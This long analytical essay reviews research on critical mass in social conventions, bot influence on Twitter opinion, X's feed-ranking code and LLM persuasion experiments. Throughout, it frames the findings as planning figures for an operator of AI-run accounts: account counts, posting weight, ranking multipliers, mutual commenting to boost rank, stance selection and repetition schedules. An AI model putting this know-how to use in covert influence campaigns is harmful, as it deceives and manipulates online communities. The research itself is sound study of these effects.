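Centola and colleagues state that their results do not agree with models that put the critical mass at 10%. They attribute the difference to how people choose names. In the naming game, an agent can abandon a name after two encounters. Centola and colleagues assume instead that a person remembers recent encounters and uses the name that came up most often, because that name is most likely to earn the 10 cents. With a memory of about 12 encounters, their model correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices and gave a critical mass of about 24%.

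A longer memory makes the established name harder to dislodge, because people need more encounters with the new name to outweigh the old ones they remember. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the critical mass rises to about 40% when agents remember 100 encounters. The critical mass also depends on whether people like the alternative. If matching on the new name brings twice the reward of matching on the old one, less than 10% is enough. If the old name brings twice the reward, a committed minority can still succeed, but it has to be larger.

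Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value, but later papers can make it sound more general. For example, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20% to 30% as the typical range for social conventions, but adds that thresholds are sensitive to how people are connected and what they remember. The direct evidence comes from ten small groups, none of which had a minority between 21% and 25%. In groups of this size, 25% is five to eight confederates.

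The evidence against 10% is stronger than the evidence for exactly 25%. Five groups with minorities well above 10% kept the old name through sessions averaging about 45 rounds, although the basic naming game predicts a quick takeover in such cases. If a quarter is roughly right for a community of 10,000, an operator would need about 2,500 accounts. One hundred accounts could have the same effect only if they produced a quarter of what people heard, so each would have to be heard 33 times as often as an ordinary member.

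### Norms that people would like to leave

The participants in that experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied what happens when nearly everyone would be better off changing. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 societies, most with 20 members.

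In each period, participants met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then people's payoffs switched one by one to favour green, until everyone would have earned more in an all-green society. Participants paid a penalty when their partner chose the other colour, and the penalty was larger when more of the society was choosing that colour, so the first people to switch to green paid the most.

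Andreoni and colleagues derive the share of a society that must abandon blue before others have a reason to follow:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b/p)

Here b is the net benefit of choosing the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty for choosing differently from others. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%. This threshold counts everyone who has abandoned the norm, including people who might go back to it, so it is not directly comparable with the 25% in the naming experiment, which counts only people who never change position.

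None of the six societies switched to green at a threshold of 43%, but all six did at 30% and five of six did at 23%. In a further condition, participants could set the penalty themselves. Lowering it would have made the change cheaper, but they raised it over time, and five of the six societies stayed with blue. The analysis by Andreoni and colleagues suggests that people wanted to avoid the costs of a transition. Those who had just lost money to a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty on others.

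Harmful norms can therefore last without anyone defending them on principle. Each person waits for others to go first, and the penalties people impose on one another make waiting sensible. Andreoni and colleagues had told all participants how preferences would change, so the obstacle was not that people didn't know the general trend either. Coordinating expectations helped most. With the threshold kept at 43%, a single poll in which people could state their preferred colour led to change in five of six societies. Rapid feedback on what others were choosing led to change in only one of six, and it discouraged some people who might have switched early by showing them that most others were still choosing blue.

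For an operator of AI-run accounts, this implies that the choice of norm to target matters at least as much as the number of accounts. A modest push may be enough to overturn a norm that most people privately want to drop, but a norm that suits them needs a far larger one. The experiment had no planted minority, so it doesn't show how many accounts that would take.

### Populations made only of language models

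Researchers have also run the naming game with LLMs in place of people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), each agent received a description of the game, a record of its last few encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Groups of 24 agents reliably settled on a shared name without being instructed to agree as a group.

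Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to groups that had already agreed on one of two letters. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with the older Llama-2-70B. Much of the variation depended on which letter the group already used. Agents with no history picked the two letters about equally often, but groups drifted towards one of them, and groups that had settled on this stronger letter were harder to move. With Llama-3.1-70B, this tendency was so strong that groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

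Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass for every pairing within sets of colours, shapes, letters and words for emotions. In populations of agents running one DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could shift the group from one emotion word to another, while the reverse change required more than 63%. For some pairs, no number of committed agents could cause the change. These systems therefore have no single critical mass, because it depends on the pair of conventions and the direction of change. Flint and colleagues also found that a population can sometimes be easier to move in stages than in one step.

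The critical mass also depends on where the committed agents sit in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four LLMs. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the well-connected ones, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. The choice of model mattered just as much. When every agent could meet every other, the median ranged from 0.2% for one model's weaker conventions to 43.5% for another model's stronger ones.

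None of these figures measures human behaviour, and Ashery and colleagues write that they do not treat LLMs as stand-ins for people. All the agents in a population run on the same model, so a slight shared bias that would average out in a mixed group can build up. When the agents could use any letter of the alphabet, whole groups converged on "A" because nearly every agent picked it first. The agents' memories also covered only three to five encounters, while a memory of about 12 fits the human data. None of the three studies put people and LLM agents in the same group.

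Part of the pattern may still apply to people, because human conventions also differ in appeal, and simulations by Centola and colleagues suggest that the critical mass falls when people prefer the new convention. The human experiment deliberately removed such differences by using names that had commonly emerged as conventions in earlier studies.

### From names to opinions

The committed minorities in these experiments could make participants lose money for keeping the old name, which an AI-run account usually cannot do. A participant lost 10 cents whenever she typed the old name and was paired with a confederate. With a quarter of the group committed, that happened in about a quarter of her rounds, and she lost money more often once other participants began to switch. She had no prior attachment to the old name and no reason to think it more correct than "Mary", so she could change her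 answer simply to earn more.

Nobody pays people to match a stranger's view on abortion or taxes. A reader who disagrees with an account's post can scroll past it without penalty, and she may have moral or financial reasons for her view that don't depend on how many others share it. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional and psychological commitments can make established behaviour harder to change.

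Extending the threshold formula from Andreoni and colleagues beyond the cases they tested gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to overturn a convention that people prefer. Someone who prefers her present position loses by changing. If that loss is half as large as the penalty for being out of step, the threshold rises to 75%. If the loss equals the penalty, the threshold reaches 100%, and she won't change even if everyone else does. If there is no penalty, she has no reason to match anyone, so the mechanism behind the tipping point is gone.

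Some theoretical models of belief do have tipping points. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review, describes one in which agents hold sets of connected beliefs and feel pressure both to agree with others and to be consistent. In the model, a committed minority can overturn the prevailing set of beliefs. The minority can be smaller if the new beliefs fit together well, because converts are then less likely to abandon them. But the model assumes the pressure to agree, so it isn't evidence that people feel enough of it on a contested political question to produce a tipping point.

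Real disagreements can carry penalties too. In a close-knit online group, a member who voices a view on abortion that the group rejects may lose friends or standing. What members say could then behave like a convention, with its own critical mass, while their private views stay the same. Centola and colleagues think their results might apply to several online norms, including standards of civility and the kinds of content people consider acceptable to share with strangers. They also mention governments that use hidden confederates to influence "conventional behaviors and beliefs", but their experiment is much better evidence about behaviors than about beliefs.

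Forum members' choice between calling a tax on inherited wealth an "estate tax" or a "death tax" is partly a convention, and a large enough bloc of accounts that always used one term might get everyone else to adopt it. But whether members want to pay the tax depends on what they own and what they think is fair, and they don't need to agree with each other about that.

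## How posting rate and network position change the influence of automated accounts

A language model can easily write many posts, but getting people to read them is harder. Counting accounts doesn't capture this, because it treats every account as having the same number of readers.

An account's effective weight is how often people read it compared with an ordinary member. In the copying model, with 200 stubborn defenders of A, raising the weight of each of the 100 accounts from 1 to 10 increased the share of persuadable people who agreed with them from 33% to 83%. If the accounts have so few followers that people read each one only a hundredth as often as an ordinary member, the share falls to 0.5%.

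In the simplest case, an account's weight is its posting rate multiplied by the size of its audience, both relative to an ordinary member. An account that posts 20 times as often and reaches half as many people has a weight of 10. At the same posting rate, an account that reaches only 1/200 as many people has a weight of 0.1.

The defenders' activity matters just as much. If the 200 defenders of A also have a weight of 10, the accounts' share returns to 33%. When everyone can hear everyone else, how much the persuadable people post affects how long the community takes to reach the final split, but doesn't change the split.

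### Estimating the effect of bots on Twitter

In *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018), Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues tried to estimate how far bots had shifted opinion in real discussions of the 2016 US presidential debate, Brexit (from September 2018 to January 2019) and the Gilets Jaunes, or Yellow Vest, protests in France in early 2019. The bots predated the era of LLMs, and automated accounts at that time mostly retweeted other people's posts.

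The study uses a version of the averaging rule in which a user's opinion moves a little towards each post they see. Opinions run from 0 to 1. At equilibrium, each persuadable user holds the average opinion of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often those accounts post:

opinion of user i = sum of (posting rate of j × opinion of j) / sum of (posting rate of j), over all accounts j that i follows

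For example, a woman follows nine friends who each hold an opinion of 0.6 and post 10 times a month. She then follows a bot that is fixed at 0 and posts 90 times a month. Half of what she reads now comes from the bot, so it has as much influence on her as her nine friends combined. If her friends stay at 0.6, her opinion falls to 0.3.

#### From tweets to opinions

To apply the formula, the researchers needed to know who followed whom, how often each user posted, who was stubborn and what the stubborn users thought. They collected the first two directly from Twitter.

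They trained a neural network to estimate users' opinions from their tweets. To get training data, they found users whose profiles contained a partisan slogan, such as "MAGA" or "ImWithHer", and labelled all of those users' tweets on the topic 1 or 0, depending on which side the slogan supported. From the text alone, the network predicted the label correctly for 83% to 92% of the tweets held back for testing. They used the average score of each user's tweets as that user's opinion.

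These scores only roughly measure how strongly someone feels, because the neural network's output is the probability that a tweet belongs to one camp. It gave a middling score of 0.33 to a tweet telling Trump that his campaign was untenable, even though that is a strong opinion. Someone who writes ambiguous tweets will look like a centrist whatever they believe.

Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues counted users as stubborn if their average fell between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1. They cite earlier research suggesting that people with extreme opinions are less likely to change them, but they did not check whether these users changed theirs. In the US data, 7,702 of 77,563 users met the definition.

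An algorithm then identified likely bots from patterns of retweeting, and the researchers treated all of these as stubborn too. They had tested the algorithm against hand-labelled accounts from the US debate, but not from the other two discussions. They calculated the equilibrium with and without the bots in the network, and used the difference in the persuadable users' average opinion as their estimate of the bots' effect.

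| | US debate | Brexit | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 77,563 | 104,755 | 40,456 |
| Bots | 396 (0.5%) | 5,854 (5.6%) | 4,874 (12%) |
| Meaning of an opinion of 1 | pro-Trump | pro-Brexit | pro-Gilets Jaunes |
| Modelled average without bots | 0.58 | almost the same as with bots | 0.17 |
| Modelled average with bots | 0.43 | almost the same as without bots | 0.41 |

#### Why the smaller group of bots won

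In the US data, 260 bots favoured Trump and 136 opposed him, yet the bots moved the modelled average against Trump. The two groups had similar numbers of followers among the users studied, but the anti-Trump bots posted more, with a median of 475 tweets compared with 318 for the pro-Trump bots. The gap was wider among the most active 5% of each group, where anti-Trump bots each posted at least 2,331 tweets and pro-Trump bots at least 1,226.

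To test this explanation, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues gave every user the same posting rate and recalculated. The bots then moved the average slightly towards Trump, from 0.23 to 0.25, as expected from their numbers.

The recalculation also changed the result for the network without bots, from 0.58 to 0.23. Stubborn opponents of Trump outnumbered stubborn supporters by about four to one, so counting each user equally should give an average near 0.2. The average of 0.58 under real posting rates suggests that Trump's stubborn supporters posted far more than his stubborn opponents. Differences in how much ordinary users posted therefore had more than twice the effect of bots in this model.

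#### Why thousands of bots made no difference

The Brexit discussion had nearly 15 times as many bots as the US one, and they posted much more often than other users. The average opinion hardly moved, which surprised Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues. They warn against judging bots by their number without looking at the network around them.

A simpler possible reason is that the bots were split between the two sides in nearly the same proportion as the users with extreme opinions. About 33% of the bots were in favour of Brexit, compared with about 28% of those users. By the ratio formula, adding stubborn agents to both sides in nearly the existing proportion leaves the balance nearly unchanged, however many are added.

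*Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto, 2024) describes the same effect in a model where people also listen to the media. Bots split evenly between two extremes cancel each other out. In a simulation of 800 ordinary members and 200 bots that all took the same side, the whole distribution of opinion shifted towards the bots. These bots reached people at random, and Fraiman and colleagues note that bots able to target people by opinion could polarise a population more.

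In the Gilets Jaunes data, the bots changed the balance of stubborn accounts. Only 134 users counted as stubborn supporters of the protesters, compared with 1,839 stubborn opponents. The researchers then added 4,874 bots to the stubborn group. Of these, 69% favoured the protesters, and they posted about twice as often as the bots on the other side. A large shift was almost inevitable once the model treated all of these bots as stubborn, so the result depends heavily on whether the algorithm identified them correctly.

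#### What the correlations validate

The study's main weakness is that nobody observed these shifts in people. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues calculated them from a model that assumes people's opinions move towards what they read, so the results would have been the same even if users had ignored every bot.

The researchers compared the model's equilibrium with the opinions that persuadable users expressed in their tweets. The correlation was 0.43 for the US debate and 0.78 for each of the other two discussions. The model therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation between users in the US debate and about 61% in the others.

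These figures show that the accounts someone follows help predict what that person tweets, but not that following those accounts changed the person's mind, because people also choose to follow accounts they already agree with. A Brexit supporter who follows other Brexit supporters would fit the model well even if none of them had influenced another. The correlations also don't test the calculation without bots, since the researchers had no tweets from a world without bots to compare it with.

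The model's errors are also large enough to matter. It estimated average opinion at 0.41 for the Gilets Jaunes, compared with 0.52 in the tweets, and at 0.25 for Brexit, compared with 0.34.

The size of the shift also depends on who counts as stubborn. In the US data, it ranged from 0.19 with the narrowest definition to 0.05 with the widest, which counted anyone within 0.15 of either extreme as stubborn. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues consider the wide definition less plausible and call their result robust. But nobody knows where the true cut-off lies, and a shift of 0.05 would lead to a rather different conclusion from one of 0.19.

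The study gives good reason to expect posting rates and the existing balance of opinion to matter more than the number of bots. Its estimates of how far the bots shifted anyone's opinion are much less reliable.

### A few well-placed agents

*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) uses the same kind of model to study how much one additional stubborn agent could shift opinions. The agent posts only as often as the average user, but it has 100 followers chosen for their position in the network.

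This agent moved 1,197 people across the midpoint of the opinion scale in the Brexit network, or about 12 for each follower, and 403 in the Gilets Jaunes network. Average opinion rose quickly over the first hundred or so followers and more slowly after that. Network position can therefore make up for a low posting rate, because the agent's followers pass its influence on to their own followers.

These are still only about 1.5% and 1% of the persuadable users in the two networks. A user who moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as having crossed the midpoint, so the figures show little about how far opinions moved. Hunter and Zaman suspect that the agent did better in the Brexit network because more of the persuadable users there started below the midpoint (about 93%, compared with about 26% in the Gilets Jaunes network).

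The calculation also assumes that the chosen people will follow the agent. An operator can decide whom to approach but cannot make them follow back, and if none of the 100 chosen people do, the agent has no influence in this model.

In Hunter and Zaman's model, people can become harder to influence over time. For example, if someone's opinion is the average of every post she has read, the hundredth post moves her far less than the second did. Hunter and Zaman prove that people like her still end up with the same opinions as people who stay equally open throughout. The long-run outcome depends on the network and who in it is stubborn. Starting opinions can survive only if people become harder to influence so quickly that all their future changes add up to a limited amount.

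### When more contacts and more messages backfire

In averaging and copying models, a larger audience never reduces an account's influence. Keijzer and Mäs (2021) show in *The strength of weak bots* that it can when people listen only to those they have something in common with.

The simulation had 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours. Every agent held three beliefs, with three possible positions on each. When one agent sent another a belief on which they differed, the chance that the second would adopt it equalled the share of beliefs they already had in common. That chance was two in three if they agreed on two beliefs, and zero if they agreed on none.

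Keijzer and Mäs then added a bot with fixed beliefs, one of which nobody else held at the start. They varied the share of agents the bot was linked to and the share of all messages it sent, each from 5% to 95%, and ran every combination 25 times.

When the bot sent 15% of the messages, raising the share of agents linked to it from 5% to 95% changed who adopted its unusual belief. Adopters linked to the bot rose from 5% to 73%, while adopters with no link to it fell from 79% to 4%. These figures are consistent with the paper's other results only if they are shares of the whole population, which implies that total adoption fell from about 84% to 77%. Unlinked adopters fell mostly because a bot linked to 95% of the agents leaves only 5% unlinked.

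The bot was less influential when it sent more messages. When it was linked to 95% of the agents, raising its activity from the lowest level to the highest reduced adoption of its position among its contacts from 84% to 55%.

A very active bot converts its contacts too thoroughly for them to spread its beliefs. Once they have taken on all of those beliefs, they share nothing with their other friends, who stop listening to them. A quieter bot's contacts keep some beliefs in common with their friends, so they can still pass the new belief on. They also hear it back from friends who have adopted it, which makes them less likely to drop it.

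The effect persisted when Keijzer and Mäs had agents send each message to all their contacts at once, as people do on social media, and when they rewired the network so that friends of friends were less often friends. But the "weak" bots were weak only compared with other bots. Even the least active bot in the main experiment sent 5% of all messages, more than seven times as many as an ordinary agent. The most active and best-connected bots still spread their belief to about half of the population. All the agents started with random beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how a bot would affect an established consensus.

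A weight of 10 may give the 100 accounts less influence than the formula implies if it comes from a small group who read everything the accounts post. Keijzer and Mäs cite a study of registered voters on Twitter in which 1% of people accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. Under the copying rule, such people would gradually pass the message on to everyone else, but it might go no further if their friends had stopped listening to them.

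### How feeds decide who gets read

The Twitter studies assume that followers see everything an account posts. Most large platforms instead rank posts and show each person a selection, so an account's influence depends partly on the ranking system.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main "For You" feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the version released in 2025 handles a post. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user doesn't follow, and drops any that are more than 48 hours old. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or otherwise respond to each remaining post, and the system adds up these predictions, giving some responses more weight than others.

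An AI-run account with no followers can still reach people, but the system lowers the scores of its posts. By default, the system multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply. A reply from an account the user doesn't follow therefore keeps about 56% of its original score.

The system can also reduce the scores of some posts to show a wider range of authors. If X uses this setting, posting ten times as often may not bring an account ten times as many readers, although the simple calculation of weight assumes that it does.

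A post's readership doesn't change in proportion to these multipliers, because posts compete for a limited number of places. A small cut in a post's score might make no difference, or it might mean that nobody sees the post. X can also override the defaults, and the release doesn't include the values it uses in practice.

#### Paid badges, reputation and spam labels

In 2023, an operator could improve an account's ranking by paying for a blue checkmark. The code from that year multiplied subscribers' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer operate in the 2025 code. The ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, along with a reputation score based on who follows whom, but the release does not show how much either one counts.

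The 2025 code can also remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam. Grok labels posts as "slop" and low quality too, but the release doesn't define any of these terms, so outsiders cannot tell how many AI-written posts the filter would catch or how many ordinary people's posts it would remove by mistake.

Ranking rules also change quickly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X released its code again in January 2026, and that the ranking weights it published in August cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A post likely to draw arguments would have lost some of its advantage, even if its author changed nothing. An estimate of an account's weight from 2023, or even early 2026, may no longer hold.

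#### What the feed favours

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an external audit of X that ran 1,120 synthetic accounts in 2024 and compared each account's For You feed with its chronological feed of followed accounts. The For You feed contained significantly more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning content, but there was no significant overall increase in left-leaning or high-reach content.

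*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier Twitter experiment that showed a similar political difference. The experiment assigned about two million users to a chronological feed and found that the ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. It found no evidence that the ranking favoured extreme groups.

If these patterns still hold, two sets of 100 accounts with the same followers and posting rates could differ in influence because of what they argue for and how angrily they argue. Neither study measured whether a feed treats automated accounts differently from people who post the same things.

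*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, found that a post's rank was related to how quickly it attracted comments. A group of accounts could try to raise the rank of their posts by commenting on one another's. The relationship alone doesn't show how well that would work, because a prominent position also attracts comments.

The most direct way to estimate the weight of the 100 accounts would be to count views. Suppose their posts receive 50,000 views from other members in a week, while posts by the 9,900 people receive 990,000. That is 500 views per account and 100 per person, so each account has a weight of 5. Against 200 defenders with ordinary audiences, the copying model would then give the accounts 71% of the persuadable people. But a view only means that a post appeared on someone's screen, so the true weight would be lower if people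 scrolled past the accounts' posts more often than past their friends'.

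## How far AI-written messages move people who hold views of their own

When people keep some weight on a fixed view of their own, a few agents that never change position can move them only part of the way toward that position. How far they move depends on how much weight they give their own view and how persuasive the messages are.

### An anchor in the averaging rule

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, introduced in the 1990s, adds an anchor to averaging. In each round, a person gives weight λ (lambda) to what she hears and the remaining 1 − λ to a fixed view, usually the one she started with:

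next opinion = λ × (average of what she hears) + (1 − λ) × (her fixed view)

If λ is 1, she is an ordinary averager, and if λ is 0, she is stubborn. Proskurnikov and Tempo write that, unlike many opinion models, this one is supported by experiments with small and medium-sized groups. In one of their numerical examples, a stubborn agent stays at 0.6 while three others start at −1, −0.2 and 1. If those three put no weight on their starting views, they all end up at 0.6. If they keep between 21% and 29% of their weight on those views, they settle at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

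To apply the rule to the community of 10,000, put A at 0 and B at 1. A share z of what each person reads comes from the AI-run accounts, which stay at 1, and the rest comes from other people, whose average opinion is x. Everyone's fixed view is 0, so the anchor adds nothing to the sum:

next x = λ × (z + (1 − z)x)

Opinion stops moving when the next x equals the current one, which happens at

x = λz / (1 − λ(1 − z))

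The table shows how far this moves people, as a percentage of the distance from A to B. The 100 accounts have a 1% share on a complete graph, and would have a share of roughly 10% with an effective weight of 10.

| Weight on others (λ) | Accounts write 1% of what people read | Accounts write 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Total conversion therefore requires λ to be exactly 1. An anchor with just 1% of a person's weight halves the effect of the 100 accounts, because it pulls as hard as they do. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that the model is equivalent to plain averaging with one extra stubborn agent per person, fixed at that person's own view, which here is A.

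Most of the movement in the table comes from people influencing one another. With λ at 0.9 and z at 1%, the accounts' own posts move people 0.9% of the way in the first round. The other seven percentage points or so build up as people who have shifted slightly read one another's posts. An experiment that shows a message to isolated individuals does not measure this second effect.

### Views too far away to count

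Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, a message's pull is proportional to its distance from a person's own opinion, so more extreme messages pull harder. But in bounded confidence models, people ignore any opinion too far from their own. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (Mobilia, 2012) describes the usual result as a frozen mixture of groups that no longer influence one another.

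Suppose people on the 0-to-10 scale listen only to opinions within 3 points of their own. If everyone starts at 0 and the accounts argue for 10, nobody moves, no matter how large λ is or how often the accounts post. The operator would do better to start the accounts at 3 and raise their position as people followed, but then the accounts would no longer be stubborn agents.

A moderate position has an advantage in such a population. If members are spread across the scale, accounts at 5 can reach people from 2 to 8, while accounts at 10 reach only those from 7 upwards, who mostly agree with them already.

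### What experiments have measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking, for nine minutes on average, to one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for a particular position. Averaged across versions of the AI, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by an estimated 15.9 points overall.

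The AI persuaded people mainly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling it to use information raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. An operator also would not need a leading company's model. The researchers raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9 by having it choose the most promising of several candidate replies, which put it on a par with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

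Attitudes to well-known politicians moved less. In an experiment that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The conversations took place in late summer 2024 and lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect is larger than political advertising achieves on average.

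In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people discuss UK policies or a charity with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. On policy, random laypeople shifted attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them raised their effect to only 9.7 points.

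The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied the coached debaters. An account that writes short posts would probably lose much of this advantage, though it might still be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member.

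#### Attitudes and actions

Changing people's minds and getting them to act seem to be separate effects. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero.

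Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The 100 accounts might therefore get a sympathetic minority to sign, post or donate without converting anyone. The community's opinion might then seem to have shifted when people who already supported B had only become more active.

### From a paid conversation to a post in a feed

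These experiments gave the persuader favourable conditions. Participants received payment, stayed for at least two exchanges and heard no reply from the other side. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the *Nature* experiment also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

A post is more like a fixed message than a conversation. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word argument instead of having a conversation. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the argument, which implies that the text alone moved people by about 7 points. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 people that AI-written messages changed attitudes even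 on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though the larger Hackenburg experiments found a clear difference.

All these studies showed participants the message directly, but most people on a platform don't look at such messages. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) ran paid Facebook posts for a US racial justice organisation, reaching about a million users. They randomly varied whether a post appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Real users had written all the comments.

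About 0.3% of users clicked to expand a post that had comments, compared with about 0.25% for a post without them. Users could see what the comments argued only after clicking, so those arguments could have influenced only about three in every thousand users. If reading the comments moved each of those three by 7 points, the average shift across everyone who received the post would be about 0.02 points. People may pay more attention to discussions in a community they chose to join than to an advertisement, but the difference would have to be enormous for a feed to come close to the conditions of a survey.

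Among the few who looked, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments, while supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, where participants saw the comments alongside the posts, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%. Accounts that argue for B in a community that agrees on A would always be writing opposing comments, so they may get more than their share of attention. They would also promote the posts they attack, because opposing comments raised clicks to the organisation's website by about 15%.

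*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes a covert experiment that tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users between November 2024 and March 2025. The users had not signed up for a study, but the experiment took place in r/ChangeMyView, a forum whose members invite others to challenge their opinions.

### What a ten-point shift says about λ

Suppose a participant starts at 50 on the agreement scale, talks to an AI that argues for 100, and ends at 60. She has moved a fifth of the way to the AI's position. She read nothing else during the conversation, so z was 1, and her λ under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule would be 0.2.

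Putting that figure into the formula for the community, with z at 1%, gives a final shift of 0.25%. But a woman with no anchor who gives 80% of her weight to her current opinion could also move the same ten points, and the 100 accounts would eventually convert her completely. A single before-and-after measurement is therefore not enough to determine which of the two women was measured.

Most of the effect fades over time. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same policies again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

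Either an anchor or the influence of other people could have caused this decline. The participants were scattered individuals whose friends and colleagues had not talked to the AI. Even without an anchor, a participant would drift back to where she began if she went back to averaging the opinions around her. If the AI had moved her whole social circle at once, nobody would have been left to pull her back. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to expose entire connected groups and follow them for months.

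The experiments give clearer evidence on bounded confidence, the idea that people ignore views too far from their own. In the 2026 contest, 48% of the people who had initially opposed the AI's position supported it by the end of the conversation. The 2025 experiments also found larger shifts among people who disagreed, which fits averaging better than a strict cut-off. The distance between views may still matter on a platform, where an opponent can scroll past the message.

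### Fading and repetition

Even if the effect of a single message fades, an operator's accounts can keep posting, so the long-run effect depends on whether people see new messages faster than the effects of earlier ones wear off.

Let each exposure close a fraction p of the distance that remains, and let a fraction r of the total shift survive until the next exposure. After many repetitions, the shift just before each new exposure settles at

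rp / (1 − r(1 − p))

This is the Friedkin–Johnsen formula again, with p in place of z and r in place of λ. Fading limits the effect of repetition just as an anchor limits the effect of the accounts.

The table assumes that 40% of a shift survives each month, close to the 2025 result. The conversation closes a fifth of the distance. A post closes a hundredth as much, but this figure is a guess because the experiments above do not measure it.

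| Frequency | Conversation (closes 20% of the distance) | Post in a feed (closes 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12% | 0.1% |
| Weekly | 46% | 0.8% |
| Daily | 87% | 6% |

Under these assumptions, a weekly conversation would keep people almost halfway to B for as long as the conversations continued. Repetition could be more powerful than the table suggests, because fading seems to slow down over time. A loss of 60% every month would leave only a ten-thousandth of the effect after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found that about 14% remained. Repetition could also be less powerful, because facts are what persuaded people, and the tenth conversation on a topic has fewer new ones to offer than the first.

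Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversation as an open question. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help answer it. In the study, 770 Italian participants each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation, and reported after each one how far their opinion had changed. The researchers instructed the models to point out fallacies and stay on the subject rather than argue for a fixed position, so the models were not quite stubborn agents.

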